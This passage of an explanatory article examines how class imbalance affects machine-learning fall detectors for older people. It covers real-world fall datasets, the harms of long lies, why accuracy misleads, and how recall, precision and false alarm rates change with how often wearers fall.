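# Class imbalance in fall detection: why health-monitoring models miss rare emergencies, and what reduces the misses

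## Falls, fall detectors and how rare a fall is in the data

Fall detection uses sensor signals to recognize automatically that a person has just fallen, so that an alert can reach someone able to help. Most of the research concerns older people. Cameras and radar can detect falls inside a room, but much of the research uses wearable motion sensors on a belt, in a phone or in a watch. Many of these detectors use a machine-learning model, trained on labelled recordings, to classify short stretches of signal as "fall" or "no fall".

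Nearly all of the signal records ordinary movement, such as walking, sitting down or turning over in bed, which researchers call activities of daily living (ADL). Falls make up almost none of it. This difference in size between the two classes is called class imbalance. Because of it, a program can label almost every stretch of signal correctly and still miss most falls. A missed fall can leave someone on the floor for a long time, unable to get up, which is known as a long lie.

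Researchers largely agree on the definition of a fall. *The FARSEEING real-world fall repository* (Klenk, Schwickert and colleagues, 2016) defines it as an unexpected event in which a person "comes to rest on the ground, floor, or lower level". The World Health Organization (WHO) definition uses "inadvertently" instead of "unexpected". Neither version requires an injury or a hard landing. Sliding off the edge of a bed counts as a fall, and lying down on a mat to exercise does not, although a motion sensor cannot directly measure intention.

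About 30% of people over 65 fall at least once a year, according to Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*. In the United States, one in four older adults, or over 14 million people, report a fall each year (CDC, *Older Adult Falls Data*).

### Detection, prediction and prevention

Fall detection starts once a fall has happened, whereas fall-risk prediction estimates who is likely to fall in the coming months or years, usually from questions and walking tests. Under the World Falls Guidelines of 2022, a prominent example of fall-risk prediction, a clinician asks about recent falls, unsteadiness and worry about falling, follows up with questions on injuries and frailty, may time the person's walking, and then assigns a low, intermediate or high risk. *Validation of the World Falls Guidelines risk stratification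 algorithm* (Pieruccini-Faria, Son and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight cohort studies with 25,027 participants and found that the high-risk label identified only 26.5% to 52.3% of the people who went on to fall.

Rarity does not explain this weak result. In the three cohorts with one year of follow-up, between 21% and 52% of participants fell, so the two classes were of comparable size. The imbalance arises in fall detection because a detector produces a classification every second or so, whereas a risk score is calculated once per person per year.

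"Prediction" can also mean, more narrowly, detecting a loss of balance before the body lands. *Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies* (Hrubý, Hrubá and Černý, 2026) describes systems that do this, for instance with electrodes on the leg muscles, which can pick up the loss of balance about 200 milliseconds after a disturbance in simulated conditions. Prevention is separate and aims to stop falls from happening at all, through exercise, changes of medication and safer homes.

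### From movement to alarm

The detector that Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) describe in *costream* uses an accelerometer on the lower back, level with the fifth lumbar vertebra. It measures acceleration along three axes 100 times a second. The usual unit is g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and a sensor at rest reads 1 g because of gravity.

The program first combines the three readings into one number, the acceleration magnitude:

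$$M = \sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2 + a_z^2}$$

Readings of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6 g, for example, give a magnitude of about 2.2 g. The method uses the magnitude because it stays the same however the device sits on the belt. But the magnitude does not capture posture, since a person standing still and a person lying still both produce 1 g.

Next the program cuts the signal into windows, short overlapping stretches that it classifies one at a time. Aderinola and colleagues tried lengths of 3, 10, 30 and 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. A ten-second window holds 1,000 numbers and overlaps the next one by nine seconds.

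Most windows contain nothing of interest, so a simple threshold check (the gate) runs before the classifier. In a window lined up with a fall, the impact comes between one and two seconds after the start. If the acceleration magnitude stays at or below 1.4 g during that interval, the window gets a score of zero. Every other window goes to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for windows that more closely resemble the falls in the training data.

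To turn the scores into alarms, the detector gives each moment of the recording the highest score of any window that covers it. It registers an episode wherever that score exceeds the alarm threshold, and merges episodes less than 60 seconds apart so that one fall, or one vigorous bout of movement, produces a single alert.

With the threshold at 0.5, the best of five classifiers detected 74.8% of falls and raised 0.35 false alarms per hour, or about one every three hours. These figures come from 20-minute excerpts of recordings, each with a real fall near the middle. The excerpts total about 41 hours of signal, all recorded close to a fall, so the hourly rate is only a rough guide to ordinary days.

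### What a fall looks like in the signal

Models of a fall divide it into three, four or five phases. This section uses three: descent, impact, and rest or recovery. During the descent the body is partly in free fall, and the measured acceleration usually drops below 1 g, though stepping or grabbing a rail disturbs this pattern. The impact produces an abrupt spike. The signal then settles near 1 g while the person lies or sits on the floor, and varies again if they get up. *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm* gives 0.45 to 0.85 seconds as the usual duration of a fall.

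Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, built their windows around these phases. Each window covers one second before the highest peak, one second after it, and a further 24.5 seconds for rest or recovery. They took the 24.5 seconds from earlier work, in which that duration best separated people who got up by themselves from people who did not.

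Klenk and colleagues show accelerometer data from a real fall. A person with a phone strapped to the lower back fell backwards while pressing a door opener. Before the fall, acceleration along the vertical axis was about 10 m/s², as expected for someone upright. It then dropped to zero while the front-to-back axis rose to 10, because the person was lying down and gravity now acted along that axis. After a short rest, the person got up in two stages and walked on.

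Many falls are harder to recognise than this one. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) uses rough bands for peak magnitude: below 1.8 g for normal walking, 1.8 to 2.5 g for movements such as climbing stairs, and above 2.5 g for hard impacts. The weakest of the 143 real falls that Palmerini and colleagues analysed peaked at 1.6 g, inside the walking band. Klenk and colleagues report falls with no visible impact, only a change of posture. A soft fall and a heavy landing in an armchair can therefore look much alike, and no cut-off on peak magnitude alone will separate them.

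### Four outcomes and four measures

*Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard vocabulary for scoring a detector. A true alarm is a fall that triggers an alarm, a missed fall is one that doesn't, a false alarm is an alarm triggered by anything else, and a correct silence is a non-fall that triggers no alarm.

In a field trial reported in *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* (2021), Harari, Shawen and colleagues gave phones with a fall detector to 23 people for 90 days each. The participants were 22 to 70 years old and at high risk of falling, many of them after an amputation or a spinal cord injury. Over the combined 2,070 days, the phones processed 14,904,000 five-second clips.

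| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall** | 27 true alarms | 10 missed falls |
| **No fall** | 45 false alarms | 14,903,918 correct silences |

The paper prints 14,903,928 correct silences, a figure that wrongly includes the ten missed falls. The basic measures follow from the table:

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real falls that the detector catches: 27 of 37, or 73%. The miss rate is the remainder, 27%.
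- Specificity is the share of non-falls that pass without an alarm: 14,903,918 of 14,903,963, or 99.9997%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real falls: 27 of 72, or 37.5%.
- The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms per unit of time: 45 in 2,070 days, or one every 46 days.

Specificity and precision give very different impressions of the same 45 false alarms, because specificity compares them with the millions of times the detector correctly stayed silent, while precision compares them with a few dozen alarms. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often the people wearing the device fall. If people who fall less often wore the same detector, it would raise fewer true alarms and its precision would drop, even with the same recall and false alarm rate.

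Specificity depends on how the recording is divided. Broadley and colleagues point out that counting the non-falls in a day requires dividing the day into pieces, and that the choice of pieces is arbitrary. Harari and colleagues counted nearly 15 million clips with no fall and no alarm because their phones worked in five-second clips. One-minute clips would have given about 1.2 million, and a slightly lower specificity for the same alarms.

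Six of the ten missed falls did not pass the phone's 2 g threshold, so the classifier never scored them. In at least one of those six, the person was not carrying the phone. Of the other four, three were falls onto one knee. Among the 45 false alarms, 19 were stumbles that the participants confirmed and 16 came from dropping the phone.

### How rare a fall is

The figure that fall-detection papers repeat most often is Bagalà and colleagues' estimate that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of sensor wear, or some 300 person-years. The estimate assumes one fall per person every three years. With a ten-day battery, that would mean 10,000 separate rounds of measurement.

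It therefore takes about 1,000 days to record one fall. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a detector that starts a new window every second processes about 86 million windows for each fall. A device worn for only ten hours a day would still process 36 million.

The number of windows per fall varies a great deal with who wears the device. Klenk and colleagues give 0.3 falls per person-year for older people living at home and more than 3 for high-risk patients. The higher rate would bring the number down to around 10 million windows per fall. Participants in the phone trial fell even more often, about once every 56 days, yet the phones still processed about 400,000 clips per fall. Falls are also rare when measured by duration. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a home-monitoring dataset with 270 seconds of falls in more than two million seconds of recording.

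Training data look much less imbalanced than this because researchers trim them. Palmerini and colleagues had 180 hours of ordinary activity, or about 648,000 windows at one per second. Their 1.4 g gate left 20,783, against 143 windows with falls. That ratio of about 145 to 1 is high for most classification problems but much lower than what a deployed detector faces. The 20-minute excerpts in the costream study also limit the imbalance, to at most about 1,200 windows for each fall.

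### The FARSEEING repository

The main source of data on real-world falls is FARSEEING, a repository that an EU-funded research consortium began building in 2012. By the end of 2015 it held 208 verified falls. Aderinola and colleagues (2026) attribute them to 92 people, while Klenk and colleagues counted 94, with a mean age of 76. The signals come from sensors on the lower back (72%) or the thigh (28%), and most have 100 readings a second.

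Verifying the falls took a lot of work because people often misremember when they fell. Two raters independently searched each recording for the reported fall, and an expert panel settled the roughly 5% of cases where the raters disagreed. In 77 recordings, nobody could find or confirm the reported fall.

Even after this procedure, a fall that nobody reported stays in the data as ordinary activity, so detecting it counts as a false alarm. The people in the repository are also not typical of older people in general, because most belong to high-risk groups, such as geriatric rehabilitation patients and people with Parkinson's disease or ataxia. Klenk and colleagues note that older people living at home are under-represented.

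Access is also limited. The consortium offers a sample of 20 falls on request, and a scientific board decides on proposals to use the rest. This is one reason studies of FARSEEING data can use quite different numbers of falls. Palmerini and colleagues used 143 falls from 40 people, whereas *A Feature Engineering Method for Smartphone-Based Fall Detection* had only 22 to test on. The multiple sclerosis recordings are a newer, public alternative. According to *Movement Intensity in the Minutes Before a Fall*, the study behind them enrolled 34 people and followed each for eight weeks.

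Most datasets use simulated falls because volunteers can fall on request, while people would have to wear devices for years to record real falls. For example, the 400 falls in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* came from 16 students dropping onto an air mattress.

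## What a missed fall costs and why the miss rate measures reliability

When a detector misses a fall, the person is no better off than someone with no detector. They have to get up, call out or wait until somebody finds them, and much of the harm depends on how long that takes. Clinicians usually define a long lie as more than an hour on the floor, but definitions vary. Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach (2023), in *Concept of the term long lie*, reviewed 22 studies and found definitions that started at five minutes, ten minutes or an hour, and several with no time limit.

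### How common long lies are

Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 in Cambridge, England, for a year. They collected details of each fall through weekly postal reports, phone calls and visits from a nurse. Sixty-six people fell, 265 times in all. They were alone in 82% of these falls and could not get up without help in 66%. Forty falls (15%) led to an hour or more on the floor, and 26 of those led to more than two hours. Because most of the 66 fell more than once, the risk per person was higher, and 20 of them (30%) spent an hour or more on the floor at least once during the year.

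Every long lie followed a fall that nobody saw. Among the 143 falls in which the person was alone and could not get up, 28% ended in a long lie. Carers supplied most of the times spent on the floor, and Fleming and Brayne think errors in those times probably understate the problem.

The share is similar in an ambulance sample. Simpson, Bendall and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemiology of Emergency Medical Service Responses to Older People Who Have Fallen*, analysed 1,610 ambulance attendances to people aged 65 and over in New South Wales, Australia. In 13% of them, the person had spent more than an hour on the floor, by their own or a witness's estimate. Neither this percentage nor the Cambridge one applies directly to a typical fall detector user, because the ambulance sample leaves out falls for which nobody called an ambulance and the Cambridge group is much older than most users.

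### What follows a long lie

Fleming and Brayne list pressure sores, carpet burns, dehydration, hypothermia and pneumonia among the complications of lying on the floor for a long time after a fall. Staying in one position for a long time can also cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that releases the contents of damaged cells, which can injure the kidneys. According to *Rhabdomyolysis in older adults*, the most common cause in this age group is prolonged immobilisation, usually after a fall.

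In the Cambridge group, 12 of the 20 people who had a long lie went into hospital because of a fall during the year. After adjustment for age, sex and mobility, their odds of admission were four times those of the other people who fell (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.3). They also had about four times the odds of a serious injury. More of them moved into long-term care, but after adjustment that difference could have been due to chance.

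These associations do not show how much harm the time on the floor does by itself. A broken hip keeps a person on the floor and also sends them to hospital, so long lies and admissions would be correlated even if the wait did no harm.

In *Older patients presenting with a fall and long lie*, Walters and Baxter looked for muscle damage in the notes of 370 patients over 80 without trauma who came to a Southampton emergency department after a fall and a long lie. Of the 242 patients with a blood test for creatine kinase, a marker of muscle breakdown, 146 had a normal result. The level did not correlate strongly with the length of the lie, though the notes often recorded the time on the floor poorly, which would weaken any correlation. Only 15 of the 370 triggered an acute kidney injury warning. Most of these patients seem to have escaped muscle damage, the complication that doctors look for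 first.

### The claim that half die within six months

Papers on fall detection often cite a much starker figure to justify the work. Bagalà and colleagues, for example, write that half of the older people who experience a long lie die within six months, even if the fall itself did not injure them.

The figure comes from a survey, published in 1981, of 125 people aged 65 and over who fell at home. Six general practices in and near Birmingham, England, reported the falls, and a research nurse visited each person within a week. Twenty people had spent more than an hour on the floor. About half of them died within six months, and 11 (55%) had died within a year. Simpson and colleagues report the one-year figure of 55% as the six-month figure.

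The claim therefore rests on about ten deaths among 20 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73% for the true share. The sample was also unusual, because the practices heard of only about one fall in 20, mostly those that caused an injury. People who fell were already sicker and less mobile than the comparison group of the same age and sex, and a quarter of them died within the year, against 6% of that group. Among the 105 people who fell but did not lie on the floor for long, 20% died. Long lies were associated with a higher death rate, but the survey could not separate the effect of lying on the floor from the effect of being too frail to get up.

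Later studies have mixed results. *Persons found in their homes helpless or dead* (1996) covers 367 people whom paramedics in San Francisco found helpless or dead at home over 12 weeks. Mortality was 67% among those who had been helpless for an estimated 72 hours or more, and 12% among those helpless for less than an hour. Falls were only one of the causes, and the deaths include people already dead when the paramedics arrived.

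Cannon, Shaw and colleagues, in *Ambulance response times and mortality in elderly fallers*, studied 503 older people whom an ambulance crew attended after a fall and found no link between time on the floor and death within 90 days. Of the 178 who were still on the floor when the crew arrived, the 14 who later died had spent an average of 59 minutes there, compared with 98 minutes for the survivors. Cannon and colleagues conclude that long waits are not leading to deaths in this group, but 14 deaths are too few to establish that. Their sample also includes few of the very long periods on the floor that looked dangerous in San Francisco.

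*Exploring the impact of experiencing a long lie fall* (2022), a systematic review, found only four studies that met its criteria. *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), the protocol for a larger study, calls the published evidence "sparse and outdated" and the link with mortality inconclusive. The researchers plan to analyse about 16,000 documented long lies from ambulance calls in Yorkshire, with at least a year of follow-up, and to investigate how long someone can lie on the floor before it becomes harmful. The protocol also notes that call handlers currently tell people who have fallen not to drink until someone has assessed them, in case they need surgery, so this advice may cause some of the dehydration seen after long lies. The study's trial registry entry, *Impact of having a long lie after a fall* (ISRCTN, 2025), still listed it as ongoing in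 May 2026.

Long lies are common among very old people who fall alone, and are often associated with injury and hospital admission. The evidence that they kill half of those affected within six months is much weaker than the claim's frequent repetition suggests.

### Why an alarm button is not enough

Many older people already have a way to call for help. In the Cambridge study, people had a pendant or a call bell in 141 of the 143 falls in which they were alone and could not get up. They did not use it in 113 (80%) of those 141 falls. Thirty-eight of the 141 falls led to a long lie, and in 37 of those the person had not used the alarm. Only one or perhaps two of the 28 falls in which the person called for help led to a long lie.

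The people interviewed gave varied reasons for not calling for help. One had taken off her pendant alarm for the night, could not reach it from the floor, and lay there until morning. Another was wearing hers but feared that using it would lead to a hospital stay. Others wanted to get up by themselves. Severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of a long lie about eightfold, probably because people with dementia are the least likely to call for help. Fleming and Brayne suggest automatic detectors for this group in particular.

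Some groups use alarms more often. *Fall incidents unraveled* analyses video of 26 falls by three frail older people who had staff on call. They used an alarm in 14 of the falls and left it unused in five. They spent an average of 11 minutes on the floor when they called and 28 minutes when they did not and were alone, but the sample is so small that this difference could easily be chance.

### What false alarms cost

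A detector that raised an alarm at every bump would miss almost no falls, but people would be unlikely to keep it. Fleming and Brayne quote a daughter whose mother refused a call alarm because she thought it would keep going off by mistake. The mother already worried about the emergency pull cords in her flat, and often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off in case she pulled the wrong cord. Walking around in the dark could itself cause a fall.

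Automatic detectors can raise false alarms far more often than an anxious person with an alarm cord. Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on one-day recordings from three people who fell often, and counted between 3 and 85 false alarms a day. They also describe an earlier trial in which two teams of older volunteers wore a detector for 833 hours. Nobody fell, and the detector raised 42 false alarms, about one every 20 hours.

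The most promising classifier that Palmerini and colleagues tested, a support vector machine, raised 0.56 false alarms per hour of ordinary activity, or five to six over ten waking hours. At that rate, ten thousand users would generate about 56,000 false alerts a day, more than the roughly 50,000 visits to falls that the Yorkshire ambulance service makes in a year. No service could send a crew to each alert, so someone would have to phone the wearer first.

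Even a small share of needless visits would take up a lot of crew time. In the Australian data, when a crew attended a fall and took nobody to hospital, it was typically 54 minutes from the emergency call until the crew was free again. A crew on a needless visit cannot help anyone else who has fallen, so a false alarm can prolong another person's long lie.

The effect of false alarms on the people who answer them is harder to measure. These people notice the alarms but not the hours without one, so even a detector with few false alarms can look unreliable to them. In the smartphone trial by Harari and colleagues, false alarms were rare but still outnumbered the real ones. A relative who has answered several false alarms may be slower to answer the next alarm, a pattern that hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Bagalà and Palmerini and their colleagues ran their detectors on stored recordings,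 so nobody received the alerts and the studies could not measure how many people would have ignored them or taken off the device.

### Probability of failure on demand

Many safety devices, such as airbags, sprinkler valves and emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, are idle nearly all the time. Safety engineers rate such a device by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when the event it guards against occurs. The calculation excludes the hours when the device is not needed.

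For a fall detector the demand is a fall, and failure means no alarm:

$$\text{probability of failure on demand} = \frac{\text{falls without an alarm}}{\text{all falls}} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

The miss rate equals the probability that a fall detector will fail in use, but only if it counts every fall, including those that happen while the device is charging or in a drawer. A miss rate measured only on recordings from people wearing the sensor leaves these falls out, so it understates that probability.

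Engineers multiply this probability by how often demands occur, in this case falls, to estimate how often a system will fail. Older people living at home typically fall 0.3 times a year, so a detector with a miss rate of 0.19 would miss about one fall per user every 17 or 18 years. For a high-risk patient who falls three times a year, it would miss about one every 21 months.

The miss rate of 0.19 is based on results from Palmerini and colleagues, who report a recall above 80%. Their false alarm rate and F-measure (a score that combines recall and precision) are consistent with 116 detected falls out of 143, a recall of 0.81. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, can be used for comparison. It defines four bands, called safety integrity levels, for protective functions that are called on no more than once a year.

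| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Equivalent recall | Falls missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 90% to 99% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 99% to 99.9% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 99.99% to 99.999% | 0.01 to 0.1 |

A detector with a recall of 0.81 misses 190 falls per 1,000, nearly twice the upper limit for level 1. It missed 27 of the 143 falls, but could have missed at most 14 to reach even that level.

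The comparison shows how large the gap is but does not work as a pass mark. Engineers set the level a device must reach according to the harm its failure would cause. A failed shutdown in a refinery can kill many people, whereas 43% of the falls in the Cambridge study ended with the person off the floor within five minutes. Engineers assessing the risk for a fall detector might therefore reasonably require less than level 1. Someone who falls three times a year also exceeds the demand rate for which these bands apply.

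The probabilities in IEC 61508 also mainly describe a different kind of failure, where hardware develops a hidden fault, such as a valve that sticks. An engineer can test the valve every year and repair any fault. A detector that misses a slow slide off the bed has no broken part to repair, and will probably miss the next slide as well. The standard treats design faults like this separately, through rules on how engineers develop and check a system.

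An average miss rate may describe no particular user. Suppose everyone falls equally often, and the detector catches 90% of falls for nine users in ten and none for the tenth, who might always sink slowly to the floor. The overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the average miss rate is 19%, but the detector misses 10% of falls for most users and 100% for the tenth.

In Palmerini and colleagues' data, the people who fell had a median of two falls each, but one person contributed 23. If the falls were independent, the true miss rate would lie between about 13% and 26%. But falls by the same person resemble each other, so the real range is wider, and a few people can change the average a lot.

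Clustering also limits how much a second sensor reduces misses. Two detectors that each miss 19% of falls would together miss under 4% if their misses were independent. But if both rely on detecting a hard impact, they will miss the same soft falls, and the combined miss rate will stay close to 19%.

### The case for judging a detector by its misses

The reasoning behind this use of the miss rate has four premises:

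1. People wear a fall detector for the sake of a rare event.
2. Scores averaged over all windows mostly reflect the hours in which nothing happens.
3. Nobody receives a signal when the detector misses a fall.
4. Wearers and their families come to rely on the device.

If all four hold, a device can have a good average score and still fail at its purpose, and the people who depend on it may not find out until it misses a fall. The miss rate should then come first when judging the device.

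Bagalà and colleagues mention another benefit of fall detectors, a greater sense of security. Less fear of falling can make a person more active. But the wearer feels safer because they believe the alarm will work, and if the device misses many falls, that belief is false.

In the smartphone trial, the detector mislabelled 55 of 14,904,000 clips. A phone that never raised an alarm would have mislabelled only 37, one for each fall, so it would have been more accurate while detecting no falls. This is a reason to reject accuracy as the headline figure. It does not establish that misses matter more than false alarms, because a report can avoid the problem by giving both rates.

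A missed fall is less hidden than the third premise implies. Someone who falls and gets up knows that the device did nothing, and so does a daughter who finds her father on the floor. But the manufacturer and the next buyer rarely hear about it, whereas a false alarm reaches the call centre at once. Owners also can't test the device regularly, as they would a smoke alarm, because that would mean asking a frail person to fall. Palmerini and colleagues cite a test by Chaudhuri and colleagues, which revealed that a device with a claimed recall of about 94% on simulated falls caught only 25% of real ones.

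Reliance has the least direct evidence behind it. Fleming and Brayne cite work in which fall alarms improved people's confidence, but they did not measure whether relatives phone or visit less once a device is in place. The premise matters because of an obvious objection: a detector that catches some falls must be better than none. Whether that is true depends on how far reliance reduces other help. Let $r$ be the recall, $h$ the chance that help comes within an hour without a detector, and $h'$ the chance that it comes after a missed fall, once people have begun to rely on the device. The detector improves matters if

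$$r + (1 - r)\,h' > h$$

In the Cambridge study, about 72% of the people who fell alone and could not get up were on the floor for less than an hour, or for an unknown time, so $h$ is about 0.72. With a recall of 0.81, the detector helps on average even if all other help disappears. With a recall of 0.25, it helps only if $h'$ stays above 0.63. If visits and calls dropped enough to push $h'$ below that, wearers would be worse off on average than without the detector. This calculation assumes that people always wear the device and that every alert brings someone within the hour. It also uses averages, so the benefit does not extend to a user whose falls the detector never catches.

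The objection is correct that a detector can be useful even if it falls below some engineering standard. A detector that misses 19% of falls fails far less often than an alarm button that people leave unused in 80% of the falls where they need it, but this comparison doesn't justify a detector with low recall.

False alarms can also lead to missed falls, because people may stop wearing a detector that annoys them. Suppose one detector catches 81% of falls while worn, but its false alarms lead its owner to wear it only half the time. Another catches 70% and is worn 90% of the time. If falls occur evenly over the day, the first catches about 41% of all falls and the second 63%. This strengthens the case for using the miss rate to measure reliability, provided it includes falls that happen when the detector is not worn. Lowering the alarm threshold can improve recall but also cause more false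 alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on the harm done by each kind of error. The false alarm rate still needs to be assessed separately, because needless calls also burden people who have no detector.

A high miss rate does not prove that class imbalance caused the misses. In the smartphone trial, six of the ten missed falls never reached the classifier, so more training examples would not have helped detect them. Palmerini and colleagues discarded 90% of the ordinary windows from their training data to reduce the imbalance, but their detector still missed about one fall in five. They also had to cut off every acceleration reading at 2 g to match their sensors, which removes much of the difference between a hard landing and a soft one.

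Imbalance may still have played a part. Palmerini and colleagues chose the support vector machine's settings by accuracy, on training data in which ordinary windows still outnumbered falls by more than ten to one. Choosing by accuracy on such data favours settings that bias the classifier towards "no fall". The miss rate measures how often the device fails, but finding out why requires examining each missed fall.

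### Whether any rule sets a minimum recall

Medical device law in the European Union and the United Kingdom sets no minimum recall for fall detectors. The EU's Medical Device Regulation and the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require a device to achieve the performance its manufacturer intends, so the manufacturer chooses the figure. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate-risk devices by comparing them with a similar device already on the market, so the benchmark is usually an earlier product. IEC 61508 also sets no figure and leaves the required level to a risk assessment. Standards for social alarms, such as the European EN 50134 series, and care providers' contracts may add requirements.

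A manufacturer's claim is therefore only as informative as the test behind it. Chaudhuri and colleagues advise clinicians to check the "availability (and accuracy) of real-world testing" before recommending a device.

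## Measuring a detector when falls almost never happen

Testers can combine the counts of true alarms, missed falls, false alarms and correct non-alarms into many metrics, but some of the most common ones give very little information about a detector for rare events.

Accuracy, the share of windows labeled correctly, is the clearest example of a measure that misleads when falls are rare. Palmerini and colleagues used 143 fall windows and 20,783 ordinary windows. As in the smartphone trial, a program that never raised an alarm would do very well by this measure, with an accuracy of 99.3%. Their support vector machine detected 116 of the falls but also raised 100 false alarms, so its precision was 53.7%. It made 127 mistakes, compared with 143 for the program that never raised an alarm, so its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 99.4%.

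The other four classifiers that used the same features detected slightly more falls, between 83% and 88%, but raised roughly 140 to 240 false alarms each. All four would be less accurate than a silent program, one that never raises an alarm, and so would all thirteen algorithms that Bagalà and colleagues tested. The most accurate of the thirteen reached 96.7%, while the silent program would score 97.6% on their 29 falls and 1,170 ordinary windows.

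### Precision at the rate people really fall

The support vector machine's precision of 53.7% holds only for the mix of falls and ordinary activity in the test data. Palmerini and colleagues used 143 falls and 180 hours of ordinary recording, or one fall every 76 minutes, which is more often than any wearer falls.

Precision at any other fall rate follows from the recall $R$, the number of false alarms per day $F$, and the number of falls per day $\lambda$:

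$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\lambda}{R\lambda + F}$$

The support vector machine raised 0.56 false alarms per hour, or about 7 in a 12-hour day. The table keeps the model's recall and false alarm rate fixed and changes only how often the wearer falls.

| How often the wearer falls | False alarms per detected fall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Every 76 minutes (the test data) | 0.9 | 54% |
| Once a month | about 250 | 0.4% |
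| Three times a year | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Once in 1,000 days | about 8,200 | 0.01% |

The last row uses Bagalà and colleagues' estimate for older people in general. Even someone who falls every month would have about 250 false alarms for each fall the device detects.

For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms must be as rare as detected falls. With the same recall, that means one false alarm every 37 days for the person who falls monthly, and one about every three years for the person who falls once in 1,000 days. The detector in the smartphone trial raised far fewer false alarms than the support vector machine, at one every 46 days. But among people who fall once in 1,000 days, it would raise about 30 false alarms for each fall it caught, and its precision would drop from 37.5% to 3%.

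Even with a precision of 3%, the wearer of that phone would have to cancel only about eight false alarms a year. The burden on a wearer depends on the false alarm rate. Precision matters more to whoever answers the alerts, because it is the chance that an alert is real. A test report that gives only one of these figures leaves out something that either the wearer or the responder needs to know.

### Windows and alarms

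Palmerini and colleagues assumed that every misclassified window would produce its own false alarm, although one vigorous movement can trigger several overlapping windows. They also measured recall on only one window per fall, the one closest to the impact their experts had marked, but a deployed detector has no marked impact to start from.

In the costream study, Aderinola and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring the same trained classifiers in two ways. The first used pre-cut windows, as Palmerini and colleagues did. The second ran the classifiers on each whole recording without indicating where the fall was. An alarm counted as correct if its window overlapped the period from one second before impact to 20 seconds after, and a burst of triggered windows counted as one alarm.

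QUANT, a method that summarises each stretch of signal by its quantiles, ranked first on average under both scoring methods. The order below it changed, with ResNet, a deep neural network, moving from last place to fourth of five. The two scoring methods also produced different winners in six of the 20 combinations of window length and data split. Much of the difference came from how each classifier's false alarms clustered. ResNet's bursts of false alarms averaged about six windows, against 1.09 for QUANT, so scoring by window counted each ResNet burst as about six mistakes.

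Palmerini and colleagues' false alarm rate may therefore be an overestimate. But even if their support vector machine's false alarms had clustered as strongly as ResNet's, merging the bursts would still leave over 1,300 false alarms per detected fall for someone who falls once in 1,000 days.

The period in which an alarm counts as correct also affects the score. When Aderinola and colleagues also accepted earlier alarms, the score rose by up to 0.065 in 12 of 100 cases and stayed the same in the rest. The largest increase is about equal to the gap between neighbouring classifiers in their ranking, so two studies with slightly different scoring rules could rank the same detectors differently.

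### What the test recordings contain

Specificity also depends on which parts of a recording the testers keep as non-falls. Bagalà and colleagues began with 10,050 one-minute windows of ordinary recording, many of which contained only rest. They ran all thirteen algorithms on every window and found that the smallest variation in acceleration to trigger a false alarm in any of them was 1.01 g. They then discarded the windows below that level, none of which had triggered a false alarm, and kept 1,170.

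One of the algorithms raised 39 false alarms over the 168 hours. Its specificity is 96.7% on the 1,170 windows and would have been 99.6% on all 10,050 with the same alarms. Dropping the rest periods made the test harder and more informative, but the result can't be compared with a specificity from a study that kept them.

Broadley and colleagues found the same effect within a single study, in which Bourke and colleagues tested their detector on two sets of non-falls from the same recordings. Specificity was between 83% and 91% on 367 strictly selected movements and at least 98% on all 3,466. Another team had no count of non-falls, so it assumed that each wearer made 30 fall-like movements a day.

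Broadley and colleagues point out that a specificity rounded to 0.99 on 3,466 non-falls could mean from 18 to 51 false alarms.

Reporting false alarms per hour avoids having to count non-falls, but the rate still depends on who was moving and when. In Palmerini and colleagues' data, the number of ordinary windows per person ranged from 3 to 8,503, because people who sat all day rarely exceeded the 1.4 g threshold. The most active of the 15 people supplied 41% of the ordinary windows. A different group of 15 could easily have produced a very different false alarm rate.

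Many test sets consist only of signal from around each fall. Broadley and colleagues describe studies that kept the 20 minutes before each fall, the 20 minutes surrounding it, or just the two minutes around it. This guarantees a very high fall rate and therefore a flattering precision. It also flatters the F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

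In the costream study, QUANT had an F-measure of 0.81 on recordings with one fall every 20 minutes. For someone who falls once a month and wears the device 12 hours a day, the same recall (74.8%) and false alarm rate (0.35 per hour) would give a precision of 0.6% and an F-measure of about 0.01.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

All the figures so far come from one alarm threshold. Two kinds of curve show the whole range.

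A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fall scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary window. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is called AUPRC. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of falls in the data, which was 0.7% in the data used by Palmerini and colleagues.

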